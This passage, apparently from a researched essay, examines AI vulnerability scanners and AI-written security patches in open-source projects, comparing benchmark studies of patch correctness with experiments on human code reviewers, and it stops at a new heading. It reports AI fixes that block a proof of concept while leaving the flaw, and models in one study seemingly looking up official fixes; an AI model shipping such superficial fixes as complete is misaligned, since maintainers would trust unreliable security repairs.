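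Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. These tools often offer a patch, but Stenberg wrote that it usually isn't a complete fix. He doesn't say who wrote each fix that curl merged. The project also uses two AI tools to comment on proposed changes, in addition to its human reviewers, and he believes curl's code would be worse without those comments. His low opinion of the publicity around Mythos is more credible because he isn't hostile to such tools in general.

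In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, all reported by AISLE, a company whose AI system had also scanned curl. AISLE said its system had proposed the patches that OpenSSL accepted for five of them. OpenSSL has long required two approvals for a change from an outside contributor, so AI-written patches like these should be approved by at least two people before they enter a library that protects a large part of the world's internet traffic.

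AISLE has a product to promote, and its statement covers where the patches came from, but not how closely anyone read them. Two approvals are better protection than one if both reviewers examine the patch, but each may assume that the other has checked it thoroughly. The rise in reports to OpenSSL gives the second reviewer more reason to make that assumption.

### From findings to fixes

Companies that run AI scans on other people's software have to decide how much to check before they contact a maintainer. Anthropic faced this decision in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures for 22 May 2026, compiled by Echo, which sells software supply-chain security.

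Mythos found 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Maintainers received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, and 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates. Echo cautioned that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rest may well contain a larger share of false reports.

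The severity ratings were much less reliable. Of the 27 flaws that had received public catalogue numbers, Mythos rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the maintainers. Altogether, it overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated that of one. One flaw it rated as critical was in Temporal Server, a program for running long automated jobs. The maintainers rated that flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads source code may lack information about who holds such credentials in practice.

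Other programmes give similar counts. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a running tally of its work on 70 codebases in *Issues found*. GitHub and Microsoft reported on a smaller pilot in November, which Wolf and Cochran (2026) described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

| Programme | Reports sent | Fixes made or merged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
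| Trail of Bits, August 2026 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The programmes chose different projects, the maintainers had different amounts of time to respond, and Trail of Bits also counts reports that somebody closed during triage. The difference in results therefore may not mean that maintainers fix more when someone has checked the reports properly. Glasswing's low share, 97 fixes from 1,596 reports, does suggest that maintainers were not merging patches without review, though this evidence is weaker if many of the reports had no patch.

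The Trail of Bits tally of 466 merged fixes does not show whether anyone read them. The firm links reports to proposed code changes, so maintainers may often have had a complete fix available. The tally includes each merged fix regardless of how carefully the maintainer read it.

GitHub and Microsoft had people do more of the work before maintainers received a report. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, covered six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific solution before anyone reported it privately. This process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had gone out in releases, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏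 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), another Taiwanese news report.

The researchers spent about two days on each project on average, or 12 days in total. If all seven worked full time on every project, they put in 84 working days, less than one per report. That isn't enough time to examine thousands of raw findings carefully, so software probably discarded most of them. Some of the discarded findings may have been real. When iTnews covered the MDASH scanner in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, Microsoft had published neither the scanner's false-positive rate on real software nor the number of candidates behind its 16 confirmed Windows flaws. Microsoft did report that the scanner found all 21 flaws planted in a test program and raised no false alarms there.

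The checking saves maintainers reading time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand, before any work on the fix. At that speed, one person would need about six to twelve working years to read the 21,119 Glasswing candidates that no outsider had reviewed. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, told the pilot's organisers that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing depended on maintainers' limited time.

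Sending a checked fix with each report deals with that complaint. It also gives a maintainer more reason for trust than a raw AI report does, since a researcher has already looked at the problem. But the researchers spent about two days on a codebase that its maintainers may have known for ten years, so they could easily miss that the obvious fix breaks something else. If the maintainer relaxes because experts have checked the fix, nobody who knows the code well will have examined it.

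### How the load changes maintainers' behaviour

One way for maintainers to save time without accepting fixes blindly is to limit how many reach them. In mid-November 2026, Mozilla began requiring outside contributors to ask to work on a bug and wait for confirmation before sending a fix, except for tasks marked as suitable for beginners. Mozilla cited the growing use of AI tools and the burden on reviewers, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu*. Mozilla also rejected a suggestion to make the wording friendlier while keeping the same requirements.

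This should leave reviewers more time for the fixes they do see. But it disadvantages people who have a good fix ready and can't get the attention of whoever maintains that part of the browser. A flaw may then stay open even though someone has already written a fix.

Deleting the code is a more drastic response. In the spring of 2026, Linux developers proposed removing old network drivers because AI-assisted reports about them were taking up time and it was unclear whether anyone still used the hardware. Deletion removes the flaw and spares the maintainer from deciding whether the report was true or the fix correct, which makes it attractive when there are hundreds of reports about equipment from the 1990s. For code that nobody uses, this is probably the best answer. But a maintainer usually can't tell who uses a driver, and someone with an old machine in a factory may learn of the removal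 only when an update stops the machine from connecting.

Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers by holding reports back. According to Help Net Security, the company had confirmed further flaws by hand but had not sent them to maintainers because its staff and partners could not handle any more. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed but leaves them unaware of flaws that someone else may find.

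Projects are also under pressure to release fixes sooner. Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026. Mozilla also stopped grouping the memory-safety bugs it finds internally under a single catalogue number and now publishes a separate advisory for each. This prevents administrators from mistaking 28 bugs for one, but gives them many more entries to read.

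Faster updates leave less time for testing downstream. National Herald's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* reports a November warning from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that companies with older systems could cause new problems by installing patches without adequate tests. He traced a recent Microsoft outage to the interaction of an update from four months earlier with a newer one and a change in network traffic. He said the outage had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how reviewers could approve two changes separately and miss problems they cause together.

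None of these accounts describes a maintainer merging a security fix that nobody had read. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few people would volunteer such a story about their own project. Most of the accounts also come from organisations describing their own work, often while promoting something. Microsoft announced a new security model alongside its pilot results, and Mozilla had free access to the models it was praising. Stenberg's account is more persuasive in this respect because he gave specific reasons for rejecting four of five findings and later published the full results.

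The organisations that have said the most about their review process also have the most reviewers. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warned that many open-source maintainers lack the capacity to act on a large number of AI findings, as Jacobs reported in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. Executives at large technology companies told him that they expected to move thousands of engineers onto this work for months. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone can't do that, or follow Mozilla's practice of having one engineer write the fix and another review it. If an AI system drafts the fix, that volunteer may be the only person who could review it before release.

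## How a security fix goes wrong, and how often

Many security fixes are a line or two long. A maintainer who accepts one without reading it often knows only that it stops the proof of concept, which a wrong fix can also do.

### One overflow and four fixes

Suppose a server keeps a short record for each user. It holds the length of the user's name, 16 bytes of space for the name, and a number that is zero unless the user is an administrator. This invented function, in the programming language C, stores a new name:

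```c
struct user {
    size_t name_len;
    char   name[16];
    int    is_admin;
};

int save_name(struct user *u, const char *data, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, data, len);
    u->name_len = len;
    return 0;
}
```

The `memcpy` line copies `len` bytes into the space for the name. The sender chooses the name's length, and the function never compares it with 16. A longer name overwrites `is_admin` and then memory outside the record. An AI system reports the flaw with a 40-byte name as its proof of concept, and a memory-checking tool stops the program when that name arrives.

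The correct fix is to put `if (len > 16) return -1;` before the copy, so that the function rejects any name that doesn't fit.

A fix that blocks too little might be `if (len > 32) return -1;`, perhaps because its author confused the name with a larger field. This check stops the 40-byte name but lets through a 20-byte name, whose last four bytes overwrite `is_admin`. The sender can then become an administrator without crashing anything.

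A fix can also stop the crash but leave the fault. Changing the copy to `memcpy(u->name, data, len > 16 ? 16 : len);` limits it to 16 bytes, so nothing overflows. But the next line still records a length of 40. When the server displays the name, it will send 40 bytes, and 24 of them will come from whatever lies after the name in memory, possibly part of another user's record. The proof of concept stores a name but never reads it back, so it doesn't reveal this leak.

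The opposite mistake is to reject valid data, as `if (len >= 16) return -1;` does. This check would be correct if the record reserved its last byte to mark the end of the text, as C programmers often do. This record doesn't, so the check closes the security hole but also prevents people from registering 16-letter names that would fit.

| Version | 5-byte name | 16-byte name | 20-byte name | 40-byte name (proof of concept) |
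|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored | Stored | Overwrites `is_admin` | Crash |
| `len > 32` | Stored | Stored | Overwrites `is_admin` | Refused |
| Shortened copy | Stored | Stored | Wrong length recorded | Wrong length recorded, no crash |
| `len >= 16` | Stored | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `len > 16` (correct) | Stored | Stored | Refused | Refused |

A tester who tries an ordinary short name and the proof of concept will find nothing wrong with any of the four fixes. Reading the changed line isn't quite enough either, because the correct check differs from one of the wrong ones by a single character, and a reviewer has to look at the record's definition to tell which is which.

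AI systems make similar mistakes in real programs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The program crashed in one place because code elsewhere had prepared a command's arguments wrongly. The AI-written fix added a check where the crash occurred but left the arguments wrong. Similar commands could still trigger the flaw, and some would run and silently give a wrong result. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, another AI system avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

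The crash report may encourage such fixes, because it lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 flaws whose official fixes lay outside that list. In 64% of these cases, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash by changing a listed function.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example of a fix that rejects valid input. In the programming language PHP, the `range()` function crashed when given a number and an empty list. A cautious fix could add a check at the point of the crash that rejects anything other than a pair of strings. This fix passes all the tests PHP had before the flaw was found, but it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept.

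### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

A wrong fix can get through even after people have discussed it. In 2006 Debian removed two lines from its version of the encryption library OpenSSL, and for well over a year its users created keys that outsiders could guess. Warnings from an automatic tool led to the change, but people made every decision.

An encryption key is safe only if nobody can predict it. OpenSSL therefore keeps a pool of unpredictable data from which it derives random numbers. One function adds data to the pool, and another draws random bytes from it. Both contained this line:

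```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

The line mixes the contents of a buffer, `buf`, into the calculation. In the function that draws random bytes, `buf` is where the function puts its output for the calling program. Leftover data there might make the result slightly less predictable, but OpenSSL doesn't depend on it. In the function that adds to the pool, `buf` holds the unpredictable data itself.

Valgrind, a tool that watches running programs for memory errors, warns when a program's behaviour depends on memory that nothing has set. It produced so many of these warnings for programs that used OpenSSL that real errors were harder to spot. In April 2006, a user asked Debian to deal with them. The warnings were accurate, since some of the buffers did contain memory that nothing had set.

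Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, traced the warnings to the two lines. On 1 May he quoted both on OpenSSL's development mailing list, openssl-dev, and asked what people thought of removing them. He said he had no idea how this would affect the random number generator, and that the pool might receive a smaller amount of unpredictable data. Ulf Möller, an OpenSSL developer, replied that he favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. Debian removed both lines, and the changed package entered its development branch in September.

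Removing the line from the function that draws random bytes did no harm, but removing it from the other function discarded the unpredictable data that programs were trying to add. Almost the only thing that still varied was the process ID, the number Linux assigns to each running program, which normally went no higher than 32,768. There were therefore only about 32,768 possible keys for each key type and size on a given kind of processor. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one against a server.

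Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. Installing the corrected package did not repair the keys people had already made, so they had to find and replace those keys, including any they had copied to machines that never ran Debian. Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, had the same fault.

Debian took some care over this change. Roeckx found where the warnings came from, admitted his doubts, and asked people who were likely to know. But nobody in the discussion considered the two lines separately and traced each `buf` back to the code that filled it. The lines looked the same in the message, so it was easy to give one answer for both. Möller's answer was about debugging, but Roeckx could reasonably take it as approval from upstream.

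Ordinary tests would not have caught the mistake. Programs still worked, Valgrind's warnings stopped, and any single key looked random. Linux assigns process IDs in order, so even a tester who made several hundred keys on one machine would probably have seen no repeats. Comparing keys from many machines would have worked much better. If the process IDs were evenly spread, about 213 keys of the same kind would have a 50% chance of including a match.

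### How often people get fixes wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system were wrong in ways that affected users. Developers who had never before touched the files being fixed wrote 27% of the wrong fixes. The study covered bugs in general, not only security flaws, and operating systems are unusually intricate programs.

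*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in security research. Li and Paxson also found that roughly 5% of fixes caused new problems.

Such studies can only count the mistakes that somebody later noticed, and noticing one may take a long time. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes one in plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archive files. An archive could contain a file name that made the library write outside the folder the user had chosen. The 2016 fix checked that each file's full path began with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring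 folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The project corrected this in 2025 by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before the comparison.

Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for such gaps and found many more. Their test set has 101 published flaws with official fixes, and for 40 of these they wrote at least one attack that still worked after the fix. The projects later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. The set isn't a random sample, and some of the remaining gaps may not matter in practice, so 40% is not a general error rate for human fixes, but the result does suggest that 7% is too low.

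### AI-written fixes that pass the test

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems had to find and fix flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers then checked the submitted fixes by hand, so a fix had to do more than stop the attack and pass the project's tests.

A second survey with the short title *SoK* (2026), devoted to the contest, reports how well two AI coding systems fixed the flaws used in the contest. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code produced 53 fixes that passed every automatic check, but manual review found that 20 of them (38%) were wrong. For the other system, MultiRetrieval, 26 of 57 (46%) were wrong. Among the more accurate contest systems, two got 16% and 21% of their fixes wrong. A third system got every fix right, though probably partly because it strictly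 filtered out doubtful fixes and because of which flaws it managed to fix at all. The more accurate systems typically tried several attacks on each fix, ran a fuzzer on the repaired program, or had a language model criticise the result.

Shen and colleagues built tougher automatic checks. For each of their 213 tasks, they used fuzzers to generate more inputs that triggered the same flaw, and harmless inputs that the program should handle normally. A fix had to stop all the inputs that triggered the flaw, match the output of a carefully prepared correct fix on all the harmless ones, and pass the project's own tests.

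Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original proof of concept in 97.2% of the tasks but met the full standard in only 59.2%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.7% and 56.8%. Across all 11 AI systems in the study, the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%. There were 67 tasks that none of the systems solved.

These tasks are harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies some distance from the crash. But they also reviewed Codex's successful fixes by hand and found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place. Gifts from OpenAI paid for some of the work, though the results do not make its models look good.

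Le and colleagues instead used tests that each project's developers wrote as part of the official fix. These tests usually show how the repaired function should handle inputs similar to the one that triggered the flaw. On 112 old flaws, Claude Opus 4.7's fixes stopped the proof of concept in 90.2% of cases and passed the developers' tests in 60.7%. They passed the tests that existed before the official fix in 94.6% of cases, so those older tests were little help in telling good fixes from bad. Some of the fixes that failed the developers' tests may be acceptable, because a fix can fail merely by handling an error differently from the official one.

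In the *P2PATCH* experiments, an AI system attacked 99 fixes that had blocked the first exploit, and found another way in for 41 of them. Iranmanesh and colleagues did not automatically check how much the new attacks differed from the first ones, so some may be close variants. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

| Study | AI system that wrote the fixes | Fixes that passed the earlier test | Failed a stricter check |
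|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 81 (39%) |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 (33%) |
| *SoK* | Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 41 (41%) |

The four studies agree partly by luck, since each used different flaws and defined failure differently. Still, all four put the share between a third and two fifths, and Greg Kroah-Hartman saw a similar share in his work on the Linux kernel, where about a third of one tool's results were wrong. A blocked proof of concept is therefore weak evidence that a fix straight from a general-purpose AI system is right.

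These shares are much higher than the 7% that Li and Paxson found for human fixes, but the comparison is unfair to the AI systems. Most of the human fixes had probably been through some review before Li and Paxson counted them, and nobody tested each one by attacking it. *P2PATCH* allows a closer comparison. When Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed each flaw in a single pass, its fixes blocked on average 78% of the attacks that the official fix stopped. For the 40 flaws whose official fix had gaps, its fixes also blocked 42% of the attacks that the official fix let through. So the AI-written fixes were often worse than the human ones, but not always.

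### Why published rates differ so much

The lowest success rate is in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026), from the password-manager company 1Password. Only 26% of AI-written fixes removed the flaw without adding a security fault or wrongly changing the program's behavior. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behavior, for example by making it refuse valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both.

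The researchers picked six recent flaws that needed changes in several places. One was in the Linux kernel and another in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to fix every flaw, under different settings and with different instructions. Of these 6,480 attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Six flaws is a small sample, and success varied widely from one flaw to another, so a different six could have given a very different average.

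Even the fixes that closed the flaw were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the way to a dangerous operation instead of making the operation safe. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often neutralised certain characters in a user's text before it reached a component that could run it as a command. A sound repair would replace the component with a restricted one.

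The reported success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives the rate in the same study as 47%. This is close to the sum of the 26% and the 20.1%, so it probably includes fixes that removed the flaw but broke something else. At the other extreme, older tests sometimes accepted only fixes identical to the official one. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) notes that this can reject fixes that do the same thing in a different way.

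The success rate also depends on which flaws are tested. Lbath and colleagues cite another test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84% of a set of published flaws. GPT-5.5 was also one of 1Password's two models, so the model alone can't explain the gap between that result and 26%. Older flaws are often easier to fix because the official fixes may have been in the model's training data. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of AI-written fixes on one older test set were extremely similar to the official ones. For their own tasks, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, after which almost no fixes were that similar.

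Results also depend on the information the AI system is given at the start. 1Password's models succeeded 31% of the time with correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, but only 15% with wrong information. An AI report can therefore correctly identify a flaw and still lead to a bad fix by naming the wrong cause.

When Le and colleagues gave an AI system readable proofs of concept for flaws in programs written in the language Go, the system mostly got better at stopping those proofs of concept. The share of fixes that did so rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

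Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied whether AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs, rather than security flaws, add new vulnerabilities. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects. Across about 21,000 problems, Llama 3.3's fixes introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the developers' own fixes introduced 12. On a set of 2,294 problems, fixes by the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers' fixes introduced two.

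Those rates are below 1% because the study didn't measure whether the fixes worked. Researchers also examined a file only after two of three automatic scanners had flagged it, so the count leaves out flaws that scanners commonly miss. In the invented server, a scanner might well pass `len >= 16`, and correctly, because that line is a fault but not a security flaw. The totals can also depend on very few cases. The AI system OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, but 35 of them came from three problems.

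OpenAI has by far the most encouraging figure. Lbath and colleagues report that its Defense Factory, a system that finds and fixes flaws for OpenAI's partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a process in which reviewers receive tested fixes along with the evidence, and a separate process tests the fixes again after installation. The 0.53% therefore reflects the whole process, including its filters and reviewers, while the 26% covers what the models wrote before anyone chose among the results.

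A low rate of withdrawn fixes also shows only that few people found a reason to withdraw one. Debian's change to OpenSSL would have counted as a success by this measure until May 2008, when the flaw it introduced was disclosed. Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US standards agency NIST, consider the repair of flaws the least measured part of AI security work, and note that the evidence on AI systems checking fixes comes mostly from the companies that built those systems.

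Newer models write better fixes. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5 met the full *PatchBench* standard in 42.3% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 58.2%. Both stopped more than 96% of the original proofs of concept, so a maintainer who ran only the proof of concept would have seen almost no improvement. Spending more on each task helped little. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit for Codex from $5 to $15 per task, its success rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 added nothing. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for Claude Mythos.

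## What reviewers catch, and how the source of a fix affects them

In the invented server, the fix `if (len > 32) return -1;` leaves the security hole open. A reviewer who approves it after only reading that line hasn't checked whether it works. Experiments suggest that this is common, because programmers miss many of the security flaws in code they have agreed to review.

### When nobody mentions security

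In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of new Java code for signing users up to a web service. The code had two security flaws. When a database request failed, the program wrote the whole request to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which specialists have long considered broken. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

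One group of participants got no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of them also got a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
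| The same, with a seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The checklists made no significant difference, but the instruction to look for security problems greatly increased detection. Braz and colleagues say it made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the increase in the detection rate. Across both flaws, the reviewers without instructions found 8 of a possible 66 (12%). Those who had the instruction but no checklist found 44 of a possible 82 (54%), a rate about four and a half times as high.

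A sentence of instructions can't have taught anyone why MD5 is unsafe, so many of the reviewers who missed the flaws could presumably have recognised them but were looking for other things. Nine of the uninstructed reviewers said they missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on other matters, such as readability. Three said that spotting the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that somebody would do a separate security assessment. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that regularly warns its staff about this mistake.

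Reviewers' knowledge also mattered. More than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the password in the log, and reviewers without a checklist who missed MD5 most often explained that they didn't know enough about it.

A maintainer who receives a security fix already knows that it concerns security, so the rates for the instructed reviewers are probably the fairer comparison. But the report directs the maintainer to one flaw. If the fix creates a different problem, or the same mistake occurs ten lines later, the maintainer may review the code more like the people who had no instructions.

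### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Reviewers also do much better with flaws they have seen before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text become part of a command to the database. SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in popular jokes. The other 66 reviewed a version that didn't check the range of a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative amount, roughly as if an employee could gain five days of leave by asking for minus five.

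Checking user input before the program relies on it fixes both flaws. Yet 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing range check.

The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the missing range check. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw in their code. Every participant received the warning, so some of these 20 people may have found the flaw simply because they read the code a second time.

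The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, unrelated to security, to see whether people were making an effort. Eight participants who never found the missing range check said they had mistaken this bug for the security flaw. Nobody who had overlooked the ordinary bug in the first review reported it in the second. The warning apparently made people look harder for one kind of problem, and some stopped at the first thing that seemed to match.

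In the server example, many C programmers would notice the original flaw, because they learn early on that a `memcpy` with no length check is dangerous. The fix with a limit of 32 is harder to fault because it looks like the standard solution. A reviewer has to ask whether 32 is the right number, and nothing in the line itself suggests that it might not be.

### More reviewers and more experience

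Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues that had similarly poor results. Edmundson and colleagues hired thirty developers and told them to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found all seven known flaws, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report a suspected flaw.

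A second reviewer helps if the two people miss different things. Suppose each has a 46% chance of noticing the password in the log, as the instructed reviewers did. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it 71% of the time. If each has only a 3% chance, as the uninstructed reviewers did, that figure falls to 6%. OpenSSL's rule of two approvals helps a good deal when both people are looking for security problems, and very little when neither is. Real reviewers' chances are not independent, because two colleagues who learned the same habits will tend to overlook the same flaws.

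Reviewers in real projects do catch some security flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) identified 413 changes with security flaws among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. This isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers let through. Reviewers also seem to discuss security rarely. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

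The laboratory rates could be too low for maintainers. The participants had never seen the code before, couldn't ask its author anything, and worked for a $5 donation to charity. A maintainer who has looked after a library for ten years would know which values can reach a function. The rates could also be too high, because the participants had only one change to review. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 dropped out before finishing, and those who stayed were probably the more conscientious ones.

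### The same fix under two names

If reviewers can't judge a fix well from the code, they may rely on who wrote it. To measure this, an experimenter has to keep the fix the same and change only the name on it. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) describe such an experiment by their colleague Tyler Ryan and others. All the fixes came from GenProg, a repair program that predates language models. It inserts, deletes and replaces lines until the tests pass, taking most of the new code from elsewhere in the program being repaired.

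In the first part of Ryan's study, 24 student programmers reviewed five of GenProg's repairs, all of which passed their tests. Some students heard that GenProg had made the repairs, and the others heard that a programmer called Bill had. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the repairs' trustworthiness at an average of 4.87 under GenProg's name and 3.44 under Bill's. Trust in Bill also fell during the session, while trust in GenProg hardly changed. However, the label made no significant difference to whether students would use the repairs.

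Alarcon and colleagues think Bill fared worse because GenProg's repairs don't look like anything a person would write. A student may accept a strange edit from a machine but think less of a programmer who makes the same one. In their experiment, they therefore gave 51 programmers either real human repairs or real GenProg repairs, each labeled with its true source. This time, participants found the human repairs more trustworthy and were more willing to reuse them.

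The code differed as well as the label, so the reversal doesn't show that programmers are prejudiced against machines. Participants may have preferred the human repairs because those repairs were better, or at least easier to follow. In both experiments, participants may have compared the code with what they expected from its supposed author. If so, a label can raise or lower trust, depending on how well the code matches those expectations.

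### Where reviewers look

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of ten students as they reviewed six patches to a program for drawing charts. People had written four of the patches and a repair tool had written two, but the researchers assigned the author's name at random. Each student saw three patches under the name of a repair tool and three under the name of an invented developer, David Gilbert.

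The label had no significant effect on how many patches the students accepted, how often they were right or how long they took. With only ten participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students found the patches with a human name more readable but would rather have given a critical task to the tool.

The label did seem to affect where reviewers looked. They spent more effort on the surrounding source code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more on the tests when they thought a machine had. This finding is tentative, partly because the test statistic Bertram and colleagues report for the overall difference is too small for the significance level they claim.

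If the pattern is real, it could be a sensible reaction to a tool like GenProg, which stops as soon as the tests pass, so a reviewer might want to know how demanding the tests were. But a reviewer who only confirms that the tests pass learns little, since many wrong fixes pass them too. A reviewer could see the `len > 32` mistake in the source code around the fix, but the students looked at that code less when the patch was attributed to a machine.

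### Credit to a security tool

The experiment closest to a maintainer's situation used real security flaws and real machine-made fixes. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) gave 72 master's students 34 patches that several automated repair tools had produced for seven flaws in Java projects. All the patches had passed their tests, and the researchers designed the task so that the students would know this and have to rely on their own reading of the code.

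Experts considered seven of the 34 patches fully correct. Another ten removed the flaw but might break something else, and 17 were wrong. The students rated each patch as wrong, partially correct or correct, and chose one patch to adopt for each flaw.

The students in the study by Papotti and colleagues called 24% of the correct patches correct, and 11% of the wrong ones, so reading the code helped them only a little in telling correct patches from wrong ones. The paper reports that they recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong, although its counts come to about two thirds. By those counts, about 39% of the patches that students called correct really were. Half of the patches in the study were wrong, and the share would have been higher if fewer had been. Most of the students also had no experience of looking for vulnerabilities.

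The researchers then told students which patches came from a tool specialised in security. They told one group the truth, but told the other that an ordinary repair tool's patches came from the security tool. Students could change their choices, and in both groups more of them adopted the patches attributed to the security tool.

The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven flaws, so its specialism was a poor guide to the quality of its patches. In the group that was told the truth, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another, and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one. Papotti and colleagues think the most likely explanation is authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert. Reconsidering the code doesn't explain this pattern well.

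It is hard to say how large the effect would be for maintainers, who can reject every patch they receive. The students had to adopt one patch for each flaw, even for the two flaws that had only wrong patches, so they might reasonably have used a hint about the source to break a tie. The hint also came from the people who taught their course, and no control group reconsidered its choices without one. Still, the 17 switches away from a correct patch are worrying, because the hint contained no information about the code.

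Developers may not realise that they respond to such labels. *Trust enhancement issues in program repair* reports a survey of software practitioners, and Papotti and colleagues note that only nine of 103 thought a repair tool's reputation might influence their trust in a patch. The practitioners may have been harder to sway than the students, but people are often poor judges of what influences them. "Found and fixed by" a famous AI model is also a far stronger recommendation than the name of an obscure research tool.

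### Reading after an AI review

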